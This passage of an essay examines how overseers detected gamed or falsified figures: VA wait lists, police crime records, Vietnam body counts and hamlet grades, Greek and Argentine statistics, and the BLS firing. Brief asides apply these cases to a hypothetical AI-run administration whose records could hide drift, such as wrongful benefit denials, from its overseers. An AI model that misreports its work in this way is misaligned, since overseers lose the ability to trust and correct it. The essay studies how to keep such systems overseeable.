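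The official list also held only about 1,400 veterans and left out another 1,700 who were waiting, according to Associated Press (2014). Even an accurate average for the list would therefore have omitted more people than it covered. The Washington Times (2014) reported that by August the inspector general had found more than 3,500 veterans on an unofficial list, though investigators could not conclusively link the poor care they found to deaths.

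Casey (2014) noted in *Inspector General Finds Problems at US Department of Veterans Affairs' Medical Facilities* that before this warning, the inspector general had issued 18 reports since 2005 on scheduling problems, long waits and poor care at VA facilities around the country, none of which had received as much attention. So overseers had some independent evidence for years before the doctor's allegation made it hard to ignore.

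### Crime figures in Britain and Washington

Police forces decide how to classify the crimes they record, and politicians judge them partly by the totals. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority, which regulates official figures, withdrew its quality mark from police-recorded crime in England and Wales. Recorded crime had been falling faster than crime in a national survey of victims, and a serving constable, James Patrick, had told a parliamentary committee that officers were downgrading offences. The regulator decided it could no longer vouch for the data without needing to prove deliberate manipulation. Later that year the police inspectorate estimated that forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year.

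In 2020, a former police sergeant in Washington, DC, sued the force's leaders, alleging that they misclassified offences to lower the crime figures. The dispute became national in August 2025, when President Trump took temporary control of the city's police and claimed that its crime figures were fake. Several inquiries followed, and most of the people running them had a political interest in the result.

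The US Attorney's office, led by a Trump appointee, reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. It concluded that a "significant number" of misclassified reports had made crime look lower than it was, as Michael Kunzelman reported. Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee interviewed eight current and former commanders. Their report, *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), accused the police chief, Pamela Smith, of undermining the data and claimed that she had pressed for lesser charges that the published figures leave out. The committee's Democrats responded in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration’s Attacks* that the commanders' testimony extensively rebutted the allegation of deliberate manipulation. Smith denied wrongdoing, and neither inquiry found grounds for criminal charges, according to the Associated Press' *DC’s inspector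 general is investigating police crime statistics* (2026).

The police department's own investigators went further in some respects, accusing several officials of pressing officers to record violent assaults, robberies and thefts as lesser offences, and others of improperly editing reports. They did not find that Smith had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. The department has not released their 554-page report, but NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* describes it from a copy. In May 2026 the department placed 13 officers on leave pending termination (Lybrand, 2026, *13 DC police officers placed on leave following probe*). By late July two had left the department and 11 were still on leave (Associated Press, 2026, *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls*).

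The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) examined the controls on the data and deliberately did not test whether the published figures were accurate. Its findings help explain why errors could last. Around 2013 the department closed a unit, outside the patrol chain of command, that had checked whether each recorded offence matched the officer's description of it. Authorised users could change the offence on an approved report without a second approval or any notice to the reporting officer. The software logged these edits, but nobody routinely read the logs. Some staff told inspectors that supervisors had influenced classifications to fit the trends they expected or wanted.

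None of these inquiries appears to have produced a corrected crime rate. NOTUS notes that homicides, which are much harder to hide than assaults, have fallen every year since 2023 in police data. A real fall in serious violence is therefore likely, but the homicide figures are little help in estimating how many robberies officers recorded as thefts.

Emergency calls might reveal more, because a separate city agency takes them before the police write anything. In August 2025 a police supervisor who believed that three calls concerned one event told a dispatcher to log them under a single number. The dispatcher questioned this, and the calls turned out to concern three separate burglaries. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General recommended regularly comparing calls with police reports. The department declined, saying that call-takers have no training in criminal law and that their first description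 of an event will often differ from an officer's. That is a good reason not to treat every mismatch as an error, but it does not explain why a burglary call would lead to no report at all, or why the gap between calls and recorded crimes would grow if call-takers had not changed how they worked.

### What targets achieved, and what is lost without them

In March 2003 almost no patients in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, according to official figures. The shares in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not use star ratings, were 10%, 16% and 22%. The four health services were otherwise very similar, so this is a better comparison than most in public administration. A summary of Bevan's research by his university, LSE, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who said English waits fell "sharply and steadily".

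The comparison relies on figures from the hospitals, and English managers had the strongest incentive to distort them. In 2001, national auditors found that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. That is a small share of a national list of about a million, but nobody audited the data systematically. Bevan and Hood concluded that they could not tell how much of the reported improvement was genuine. Together with the patient survey, though, the evidence suggests that waits did fall, but by less than officially reported.

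Governments can also miss serious harm when they don't measure. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A later inquiry heard that statistical monitoring of deaths in general practice could have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood add that if Shipman had known about such monitoring, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below its threshold. By the same reasoning, an overseer can put more trust in data that people compiled before they knew it would be used to judge them.

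Bevan and Hood therefore recommend keeping targets but making them harder to game. Governments could publish how they monitor performance without revealing exactly what they will check and when, much as drivers may know where speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. They also want regular audits of the data, which ministers may be reluctant to order if they have taken credit for the results. In the Soviet Union, officials who supervised factories were judged by the same production figures as the managers, and often let them cheat. Unannounced visits are another safeguard, partly because staff talk to inspectors. Studies of nursing homes in the United States and Australia found that inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from an employee. An administration run by AI systems would have few employees to give such tips.

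## Why did so much data mislead American leaders in Vietnam?

American leaders repeatedly had to decide whether to continue the war in Vietnam, and most of the figures they consulted came from the people running it. The United States was supporting the government of South Vietnam against North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. From 1965 it relied on attrition, which meant killing enemy troops faster than they could be replaced, and pacification, which meant bringing the countryside under government control. Travis (1990) observed in *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* that policymakers and senior generals also created the systems that measured the progress of both policies.

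### Counting the dead

The best-known measure of attrition was the body count. After a fight, each unit reported how many enemy troops it had found dead or believed it had killed. Each headquarters added up the reports from below and passed the total up the chain to Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon, which sent it to Washington.

The officers who passed the counts up also looked better when the counts were high. According to *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), Kinnard, who served two tours in Vietnam, once overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't," apparently meaning that a commander who didn't find them could be replaced.

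Hardly anyone could check a body count afterwards, because the unit soon moved on and the other side often carried away its dead. Even an honest officer might not know whether a body without a uniform was a guerrilla's or a farmer's. President Lyndon Johnson asked the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in November 1967 for its own estimate of Viet Cong losses, but analysts in Washington could not recount the bodies.

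In 1974 Kinnard, by then a retired general and a professor of political science, sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. He promised them anonymity, and about 111 (64%) replied. Of these, 61% said body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio a misleading way to estimate progress, as Jones (2026) recounts in *Post-War Truth Telling*. One general wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to keep their posts, according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*.

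The generals gave these opinions after the war had gone badly, and their answers can't show how much the counts were inflated. We also don't know what the generals who didn't reply thought, but even if all of them would have defended the counts, about 39% of the whole group called them often inflated. Kinnard later told The Washington Post that 61% had said "grossly exaggerated", a stronger phrase than his survey used.

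The promise of anonymity probably helped. After the results came out, William Westmoreland, who had commanded MACV until 1968, called Kinnard several times to ask which general had made a particular comment, but Kinnard would not tell him.

### Grading the hamlets

Pacification was harder to measure. American officials in Vietnam introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System in January 1967 at the request of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. Every month, an American adviser in each district graded every hamlet there on a worksheet covering 35 topics, from Viet Cong attacks to schools and drinking water. Provincial staff reviewed the grades and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them.

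Hamlet grades ranged from A, for completely pacified, to E, with a separate category for hamlets the Viet Cong controlled. A hamlet's overall grade was the average of its scores on individual indicators. If A is worth 5 and E is worth 1, a hamlet with As for its schools and clinics and an equal number of Es for its security would average 3, or a C. Someone reading only the overall grades could not tell it from a hamlet with Cs on every indicator.

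Later that year the army hired a contractor, the Simulmatics Corporation, to test whether other observers would give similar grades. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) describes how Vietnamese students interviewed 543 residents and 66 local officials in 106 hamlets. Analysts turned the answers into grades and calculated their correlation with the advisers' grades. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship.

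| Compared with the advisers' grades | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.07 | too little information | too little information |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" from the national level down to districts, partly because most grades fell within one letter of each other. That standard was loose, since advisers and residents agreed to within a letter in 68.9% of hamlets and chance alone would have produced 66.8%. However, residents could answer questions on only 16 of the 35 topics, and more than four-fifths of the hamlets had a B or a C, which tends to lower a correlation. The security grades were more reliable than the others.

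The interviewers never went to hamlets graded E or controlled by the Viet Cong, because it was too dangerous. Danger also kept advisers away. Most visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets where they considered security poor, so they had the least first-hand knowledge of those areas.

The advisers were more optimistic than the analysts by over a letter grade in seven of the 28 districts where a comparison was possible, and more pessimistic in one. Six of the seven more optimistic advisers spoke no Vietnamese. In 70% of the districts surveyed, advisers said their only sources besides themselves were Vietnamese, and they mentioned the South Vietnamese district chief most often.

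Pool and colleagues found no sign that advisers were deliberately inflating their grades. Only one of the 40 they interviewed said he had considered how his superior would react. This finding relies partly on the advisers' own word, but their grades also did not rise steadily over their tours. Pool and colleagues acknowledged that advisers may still have left deterioration unreported. But much of the excess optimism could have been honest error by people who did not know the language and relied on officials with a stake in the answer.

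The grades did contain real information. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a later academic study, found that killings of civilians varied with territorial control as theories of civil war predict. The study used data from the same system, so it is not a fully independent test.

### Deciding who was the enemy

Leaders had to compare enemy losses with the size of the enemy force to know whether attrition was working. In 1967 MACV predicted that enemy losses would soon exceed replacements, a threshold it called the crossover point.

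Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, thought the communist force was much larger than MACV, the American military command in Vietnam, believed. In Phu Yen province the official estimate was 1,400 communists, but Viet Cong records listed 11,000. In August 1966 he argued that the national figure could be too low by up to 200,000, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21*. By December he put the total at 600,000. MACV's figure the following May was 292,000.

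Many of Adams's colleagues agreed that MACV's figure was far too low, although he later portrayed himself as a lone dissenter. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history by Harold Ford, who had worked on Vietnam for the CIA, describes a widespread view within the agency that the total was around 500,000. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran MACV's own section on enemy strength, privately told a CIA analyst that he shared this estimate but had to stay below 300,000 because "this is a command position".

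Most of the disagreement was about irregulars, meaning part-time guerrillas, village self-defence forces and others who helped the Viet Cong. MACV's figure for them, 112,760, had not changed for more than a year and a half. In August 1967 its deputy commander, General Creighton Abrams, warned Washington that including two kinds of self-defence force would raise the enemy total from about 299,000 to between 420,000 and 431,000. He wanted to leave both out.

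A 10% error in the lower total would have been about 30,000 people, while the decision about whether to count self-defence forces involved more than 120,000. An agency could have counted every full-time soldier correctly and still given the president a badly misleading picture of the war.

MACV had a respectable case for leaving the irregulars out. They were hard to count, and MACV argued that they had little military value. CIA officers replied that the Viet Cong sometimes used them in combat, and that uniformed, full-time troops did much of the same work on the allied side. But Abrams also argued that a higher total would lead reporters to "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion". Robert Komer, the civilian in charge of pacification, told George Carver, the CIA's senior adviser on Vietnam, that the true figure was "beside the point".

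Richard Helms, the CIA's director, wanted a number that every agency could accept. In September he sent Carver to Saigon, where MACV refused to go above 300,000. After three days of argument, Carver agreed to give no figure for the self-defence forces and several other groups of irregulars. Participants disagree about whether Helms ordered him to.

The agencies' joint estimate that November put enemy military strength at no more than 208,000. The previous year's estimate had been 285,000 to 305,000. The agencies explained in the new text that they had changed the categories and that the enemy's whole organisation was considerably larger, but they gave the smaller numbers first in the conclusions. A busy reader could easily mistake the change of categories for a fall in enemy strength of almost 100,000.

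The change also affected how leaders would interpret the body count. If the enemy lost 100,000 people in a year (an invented figure), that would be nearly half of a force of 208,000 but only a fifth of a force of 500,000. The comparison is more misleading if the dead include irregulars whom the strength estimate leaves out.

Officials had a similar dispute about which hamlets to treat as pacified. A 1969 memo published by the State Department's Office of the Historian describes the disagreement over hamlets graded C as central to any judgement of pacification. In the sample that Pool and colleagues tested, 44% of hamlets had an A or a B and 83% had at least a C, so counting C hamlets as pacified would have nearly doubled the total without changing any grades.

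### Falsehood, bad measures and unwelcome evidence

Falsification is part of the explanation. The evidence includes the generals' answers to Kinnard and later admissions by MACV officers about enemy strength. Colonel Daniel Graham, who had defended the 300,000 ceiling, reportedly said years later that "of course" he had not believed it. Such admissions from MACV's side matter because the fullest account of the dispute is the CIA's history of its own work, which concludes that the agency's analysts were closer to the truth.

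Leaders could not have learned from body counts, even accurate ones, whether the other side was close to giving up. In 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a private study of the enemy's will to continue, which concluded that planned American measures were unlikely to deter North Vietnam. In December 1967 CIA officers in Saigon warned that communist forces were ready to accept enormous losses in an offensive meant to break American resolve. If that was their plan, it could succeed even as the body count rose. Rewarding commanders for high body counts made the measure worse, as Goodhart's law would suggest, but it would have been a poor guide even without rewards.

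Neither explanation accounts for what leaders did with the better evidence they had. In April 1967 McNamara made an unusual request to the CIA for regular assessments, independent of the military, of enemy strength, bombing and pacification. He grew more doubtful about the war. The White House was less receptive. That September Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, asked the agency to list only positive developments. Helms sent the list with a note saying that it did not give a true picture of the war, and Rostow removed the note before giving the list to the president.

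The CIA's leaders also weakened their own officers' evidence. When Carver forwarded the December warning from Saigon to Rostow, he added that it was not the agency's considered view. Analysts at headquarters had doubted an earlier version too. Some of the agency's own advice had also been optimistic. In early 1967 Carver told Rostow that within about 18 months it would probably be clear to "all but the willfully obtuse" that the insurgency was failing. An overseer who wanted to continue could find support in independent evidence as well.

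Of the three explanations, leaders' reluctance to use contrary evidence best accounts for the decisions of 1967. The false counts and poor measures helped leaders justify those decisions, and may have mattered more to the public than to the leaders themselves. McNamara had privately admitted in 1964 that the situation was "far worse" than most of the Pentagon realised. Johnson oversaw the army, but he also answered to Congress and voters and had a political interest in showing them progress. A minister who has championed an AI administration could be in the same position. Independent evidence that goes only to that minister might never reach anyone willing to act on it.

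### What finally changed judgements

In November 1967 Westmoreland told the National Press Club that the enemy was "certainly losing". At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam, including Saigon. Reporters could see and film the fighting for themselves. Walter Cronkite, the CBS news anchor, travelled to Vietnam and told viewers in February that the war would probably end in stalemate.

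Tet did not settle the argument about numbers. The Viet Cong suffered very heavy losses, and Carver later argued that their failure to follow up showed the agreed figures had been roughly right. Judged by the body count, the offensive was an American success. It still changed minds, because leaders had said the enemy was too weak to attempt anything like it, and anyone could see that they had been wrong.

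General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the forces around Saigon, had prepared for an attack. According to HistoryNet, he later said that when he led a division, he "didn't care a hell of a lot" what its body count was. He thought that MACV was underestimating local Viet Cong forces, and he studied enemy radio traffic. His warnings persuaded Westmoreland to bring troops back towards Saigon shortly before the offensive.

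Johnson's outside advisers, known as the Wise Men, had heard optimistic briefings in November, but in March most of them advised him to start disengaging. On 31 March he restricted the bombing of North Vietnam and turned towards negotiations. CIA studies had been finding for years that bombing did little to limit the enemy's operations in the South. Johnson had set this evidence aside, but it became useful once he was willing to reconsider, and Carver later called the studies probably the agency's most important contribution to the decision.

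When Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, his staff sent several agencies a list of questions about the war and collected separate answers. This left disagreements visible, whereas Helms had asked for a single figure. *The Pacification Effort in Vietnam* (1969), an estimate from that month, also made a distinction that an average hamlet grade could hide. It reported that the government had expanded its presence in the countryside but had found it harder to make those gains permanently secure.

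Much of the record on enemy strength became public only after Westmoreland sued CBS for libel over a documentary accusing him of suppressing intelligence. The trial began in late 1984, nearly ten years after the war ended, and ended without a verdict. The historian Moïse notes that it led to the release of a huge amount of information. Hawkins and his former superior at MACV testified that true enemy strength had almost certainly been much higher than 300,000.

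## How were falsified national statistics in Greece and Argentina found out?

Governments usually publish figures on prices, jobs and public borrowing through a national statistical office, partly so that voters and lenders don't have to take a minister's word for them. The governments of Greece and Argentina falsified such figures in the 2000s. Showing that the Greek figures were wrong required access to the government's accounts, whereas outsiders could show that Argentina's were wrong just by looking at prices in shops.

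### How Greece understated its deficit

Every EU country reports its deficit and debt twice a year to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The deficit is the amount by which government spending exceeds revenue, and EU rules set a limit of 3% of gross domestic product (GDP). The reported deficit has to cover hospitals, local councils and social security funds as well as ministries. A bill counts in the year the government receives the goods, even if it pays later.

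These rules left several ways to report a smaller deficit. If a hospital received medicines in 2008 and didn't pay for them, the cost belonged in the 2008 deficit, but it was left out unless somebody reported the debt. Officials could overstate the surpluses of social security funds. A state railway's losses counted only if statisticians classed the railway as part of government, so their choice of category could change the total, as MACV's did when it left self-defence forces out of its count of the enemy.

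Official estimates of Greece's 2009 deficit rose more than fourfold in 19 months. The biggest jump came in October 2009, when a newly elected Socialist government replaced its predecessor's forecast, as EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics* (2010) recounts. bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) gives the figure the reformed statistical office reached a year later.

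| Date of estimate | 2009 deficit, % of GDP | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 3.7 | Outgoing government's forecast |
| October 2009 | 12.5 | New government's forecast |
| January 2010 | about 12.7 | Updated budget plan sent to the EU |
| April 2010 | 13.6 | First report after the year ended |
| November 2010 | 15.4 | Revised report, after Eurostat inspected the data |

Falsification doesn't explain the whole increase, because the first figure was a forecast and the public finances did get worse during the year. The Council of the EU (2010) noted weak revenue and overspending, including a public wage bill 0.7% of GDP above plan. The figures for 2008 are better evidence of misreporting, because that year was already over when Greece raised its reported deficit from 5% to 7.7% of GDP.

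EU finance ministers asked the European Commission to investigate. Its *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics*, published in January 2010, found "deliberate misreporting of figures by the Greek authorities in 2009" (quoted in EUobserver). It also found weak methods and unclear responsibilities, which left the statisticians open to political pressure. *Greece condemned for falsifying data* (Barber, 2010) reported that the Commission still had unanswered questions about social security funds, hospital arrears and dealings between the government and public enterprises. The Commission warned that the answers might lead to further revisions, which they did.

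The new government's figures had faults too. Its finance ministry had instructed that about €2.5 billion of hospital debts be added to the 2008 deficit, although nobody knew the true total and the statistical office had objected. An incoming government can benefit from making its predecessor's last full year look bad, so the Commission's inquiry was useful even though the new ministers had already admitted that the old figures were wrong.

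### What Eurostat could inspect

Eurostat had distrusted Greek data for years. In 2004 it found that Greece had misreported its deficits for 1997 to 2003. On 21 October 2009 it again issued a reservation, a public warning that it does not vouch for a country's figures.

Eurostat worked mainly from tables that governments sent it. It could check whether the tables were consistent with each other and with the accounting rules, ask questions, and visit the national statistical office. But it had no general right to go through the accounts of the ministries and hospitals that supplied the numbers, so tables that left out unpaid hospital bills could pass every consistency check. The Commission had asked for stronger powers in 2005, but member states had refused.

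In July 2010 the EU gave Eurostat access to the underlying accounts of central government, local government and social security funds where Eurostat saw a significant risk of misreporting. A 2011 law added fines for countries that misreport deliberately or through serious negligence. EU finance ministers first used it in 2015 to fine Spain nearly €19 million over health spending that the Valencia region had not reported.

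Greece sent its revised figures in November 2010 after Eurostat visited to examine its methods, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Eurostat accepted them and withdrew its reservation. Later revisions have moved the 2009 deficit by less than half a percentage point.

Even with the new powers, inspectors who read a hospital's accounts would miss a bill that the hospital had never entered. They could find it by asking the company that sold the medicines, which has its own record of what the hospital owes and a strong reason to keep it accurate.

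### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Until 2010 the Greek statistical office was part of the finance ministry. Parliament replaced it that year with an independent authority, ELSTAT, and in August Andreas Georgiou, an economist from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), became its head. He sent Eurostat the 15.4% figure three months later.

Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into him in September 2011 and brought charges in 2013. They accused him of inflating the deficit and so forcing Greece to seek a bail-out, which they alleged caused €171 billion in damages, according to The Economist's *Significant figure*. They also accused him of breaching his duty by sending the figures without the approval of ELSTAT's board. Greece had agreed its first bail-out in May 2010, before he took office, so his figures can't have caused it.

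The courts acquitted him more than once on each charge, but other judges annulled the acquittals. The charge of inflating the deficit ended only in 2019, after a third acquittal. On the charge of breach of duty, one court acquitted him in 2016, but another convicted him in 2017 and gave him a two-year suspended sentence, according to Amstat News (2023), the magazine of the American Statistical Association. The Supreme Court then rejected his appeal.

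Georgiou also lost a civil case. In a 2014 press release, he pointed out that Eurostat repeatedly validated ELSTAT's figures, whereas others had often questioned the earlier ones. The official responsible for the earlier figures sued, and in 2017 a court found Georgiou liable for "simple slander", an offence that covers damaging statements even if they are true. Amstat News (2023) reported that he had to pay €10,000 plus interest and legal costs. In May 2023 the Supreme Court annulled the appeal ruling against him.

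Two months before that, the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that Greece denied Georgiou a fair trial on a charge of breach of duty. The American Statistical Association (2025), which had long campaigned for him, welcomed the Supreme Court's decision to reopen the case. At the hearing that September, a deputy prosecutor proposed annulling the conviction and said the convicting court had misread the European code of practice for statisticians, according to *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025).

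The Supreme Court did so in 2026, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* reported that September. *Τέλος σε έναν δικαστικό εφιάλτη*, a partisan column in the newspaper Ta Nea, dates the ruling to about a month earlier and describes its reasoning. Under the code, the head of the statistical office alone decides on methods and on the content and timing of releases.

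A board that must vote on a figure can catch one person's mistake, but whoever appoints the board can also use it to block an unwelcome number. The acquittal only partly repairs the damage, because any future head of the office will know that an accurate figure once led to 15 years of legal proceedings.

### Argentina's price index

Argentina's national statistics institute, INDEC, collected prices by sending staff to shops. In 2006 Guillermo Moreno, the official in charge of domestic trade, wanted to know which shops they visited, information the law kept confidential. In January 2007, with inflation rising and an election due that year, President Néstor Kirchner's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, the head of the consumer price index, and replaced her with someone close to Moreno.

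Bevacqua later said that officials had pressed her to drop the decimals from the monthly inflation rate instead of rounding them. This would turn a monthly rate of 1.9%, which compounds to 25.3% over a year, into 1%, which compounds to only 12.7%. INDEC staff also accused the new managers of removing goods whose prices were rising quickly, and of replacing the prices shops charged with prices the government had agreed with producers. In 2008 INDEC introduced a new index with fewer products and published much less detail about how it worked.

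The false index saved the government money on bonds whose payments were linked to inflation. It also distorted other statistics, because INDEC used prices to calculate the poverty line. For the first half of 2013, INDEC reported that 4.7% of people in cities were poor, while researchers at the Catholic University of Argentina, using their own household survey, put the share at around a quarter. INDEC then stopped publishing the figure.

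Private economists had kept publishing their own inflation estimates. In 2011 Moreno's office began fining them 500,000 pesos each (more than $100,000 at the time) under a law against misleading commercial information. It fined Bevacqua too. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, responded by announcing the average of the private estimates every month without naming the firms behind them. Courts later overturned the fines.

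### An index from supermarket websites

Alberto Cavallo, an Argentine economist then a doctoral student at Harvard, measured prices from abroad. From October 2007, he used software to record the price of every product on a large Argentine supermarket's website each day. He calculated how much each price had changed, averaged the changes within each category of goods, and combined the categories using the same weights as official statisticians. He did not need INDEC's data, and Moreno could not easily fine him.

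By March 2011 he had more than three years of data, which showed average inflation of about 20% a year, compared with an official rate of about 8%. Groceries that cost 100 pesos at the start would have cost about 187 by the end at his rate and about 130 at the official rate.

Cavallo collected prices in the same way in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, and there his results were close to official inflation. This is the best answer to two objections to his Argentine results. The first is that one supermarket is a narrow sample, and its website has no prices for rent or haircuts. If online groceries were a poor guide to prices in general, he should have found large gaps in the other countries too. The second is that his father had been Argentina's economy minister in the 1990s, so a sceptic might have suspected a political motive. Several Argentine provinces also had their own statistical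 offices, which reported much higher inflation than INDEC did.

The IMF requires its members to provide accurate data. On 1 February 2013 it censured Argentina, the first country it had ever censured. It lifted the censure on 9 November 2016, after a new government had suspended the old index and launched another. The new head of INDEC, Jorge Todesca, had run one of the firms that Moreno fined.

### Why the two discoveries differed

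Prices are public, so the Argentine government could hide the true inflation rate only by discouraging people from calculating it themselves. A government deficit, however, comes from applying accounting rules to thousands of records, and outsiders need the legal right to inspect those records to check it.

Wrongful denials of benefits are closer to the Greek case. Whether a denial was wrong depends on the law and the claimant's evidence, so an outsider usually has to read the file and then look for evidence it leaves out. Publishing the number of denials would not give outsiders an independent check like Cavallo's.

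Neither discovery led quickly to a correction. Economists doubted INDEC's index within weeks, but replacing it took nine years. Eurostat's 2004 findings did not stop Greece from misreporting its figures in 2009. In both countries the correction came after an election brought in ministers who had no stake in the old figures, and Eurostat's 2004 inquiry had also followed a change of government. New ministers can order officials to re-examine the figures. If AI systems ran the administration, new ministers would have the same motive to check the old figures, but they would be asking the systems that compiled them.

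### What makes a statistical agency independent

The European code of practice, which statisticians adopted in 2005, and the United Nations' principles for official statistics set out similar safeguards. The Greek and Argentine cases give some idea of how useful each safeguard is.

Rules on appointment and dismissal are meant to ensure that a chief statistician is hired on merit and can't be fired over an unwelcome figure. Bevacqua had no effective protection of this kind. Greece now has a stronger appointment procedure. ELSTAT's *Νέος Πρόεδρος της Ελληνικής Στατιστικής Αρχής* (2026) announced in May that the finance minister had appointed Athanasios Katsis, whom an international committee of experts had proposed. The minister still signs the appointment, but would have to publicly reject the committee's choice to install an ally.

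If an agency announces its release dates in advance, a government can't quietly delay bad news until after an election. A missing figure also looks suspicious, because readers know it was due.

When a statistics office publishes its methods, outsiders can repeat a calculation, or at least notice when it changes. INDEC's decision to publish less detail in 2008 was itself a warning. Cavallo's comparison also depended on knowing how official statisticians weight different goods.

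An agency that collects its own data does not have to rely on the ministries it reports on. The Greek office did not collect its own deficit data and had to use the finance ministry's accounts. Argentina's agency, INDEC, had its own price collectors, but the government still falsified the index by taking control of the people who processed their work. Independent data collection is therefore of little use unless the agency's managers are also independent.

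Reviews by foreign statisticians can reveal weaknesses that domestic politicians would prefer to ignore. But these reviews usually examine an agency's procedures, and someone can alter the numbers even if the written procedures are good. Eurostat's right to inspect the accounts is a much stronger check.

### The dismissal at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed, without offering evidence, that the figures were rigged.

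The BLS routinely publishes an early estimate and corrects it twice, because many of the roughly 121,000 employers it surveys each month answer late. These two corrections were unusually large, but an agency that wanted to deceive the public would be unlikely to publish them. Former commissioners appointed by both parties said that the head of the bureau does not calculate the figures and sees them only when they are almost ready for release.

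The commissioner had little legal protection against removal. The law sets a four-year term "unless sooner removed" and lists no grounds for removal. The other safeguards worked better. McEntarfer's deputy took over, and the bureau published its next report on schedule on 5 September. That report showed 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's figure to a loss of 13,000, making it worse for the president than the report that led to McEntarfer's removal.

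A few days later the BLS announced that employment in March 2025 had probably been 911,000 lower than it had estimated. This is weaker evidence of independence, because most of the period the revision covered fell under President Biden, so the White House could welcome it as proof that the old figures were bad.

Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the BLS, to replace McEntarfer. Economists from across the political spectrum objected, and the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist.

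So the dismissal did not visibly change the figures in the following months. If it had, outsiders would have had a fair chance of noticing, because the payroll company ADP publishes its own estimate of private employment and state governments hold tax records for nearly every job. A subtler effect, such as staff avoiding a change of method that might annoy the president, would be much harder to detect. A lack of money can also damage the statistics without any dismissal. Earlier in 2025, the BLS had stopped collecting prices in three cities because it lacked resources.

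### When the records themselves are wrong

Independence protects how an agency compiles a figure, but not the records it receives. For example, the UK Statistics Authority could withdraw its quality mark from police-recorded crime statistics, but it could not produce a better count from the same records.

The same would be true of a statistical office that reported on an AI-run benefits agency. If the office counted wrongful denials from the agency's case files, it would repeat the agency's mistake about late documents, however well the law protected the office's director. Readers would probably trust the office's figure more than the agency's, although it would be just as wrong.

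This is becoming more likely as governments switch from surveys to administrative data, because surveys are expensive and fewer people answer them. The United Arab Emirates has a similar policy of treating digital records as the official source of core data. A statistical office could avoid the problem by interviewing applicants and checking their documents itself, as long as it didn't have to draw its sample from the agency's list.

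## Can appeals, complaints, lawsuits and journalism reveal drift?

People affected by an agency's decisions can have evidence that its records lack, and they can bring it to an overseer through appeals, complaints, lawsuits and the press. For example, a claimant who sent in a payslip on time knows that she did, even if the agency recorded it as late or missing.

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argued that the US Congress chooses to rely on such evidence. Members of Congress rarely inspected agencies, and many scholars took this as a sign that Congress had lost control of them. The paper distinguished two kinds of oversight. In a *police patrol*, legislators examine samples of an agency's work on their own initiative. In a *fire alarm* system, legislators set up procedures for citizens and interest groups to complain, then investigate when somebody does.

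Most of a patrol's effort goes to decisions with nothing wrong. Even after the benefits agency drifts, only 4 of every 100 decisions are wrongful denials. With a fire alarm, the people who complain do most of the work of finding the problem, and legislators can win votes by fixing it. Officials who expect complaints also have a reason to follow their instructions. Bawn (1994) points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that legislators can also choose whose complaints they hear, by making it easier for particular groups to reach an agency.

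This is a good explanation of why legislators prefer fire alarms, but it doesn't follow that fire alarms catch most drift. A legislator who wants votes gains little from correcting a fault that no voter has noticed.

### When an alarm is worth believing

An overseer can learn from a complaint only if somebody knows about the harm, has a reason to report it and is believable. Bawn notes that an organised group has the expertise to understand what an agency is doing, while an unorganised one must spend time and money to find out. People whose claims are refused are mostly unorganised, and each knows about her own case but not whether the same thing happened to thousands of others.

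*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models what makes a complainant believable. An informed group tells a legislator whether an agency's proposal is better or worse than the current policy, but may be lying. The legislator can learn something if the group probably wants the same outcome, if it faces a penalty for lying, if somebody might verify its claim, or if an informed party has given something up to act. If none of these conditions holds, the legislator learns nothing.

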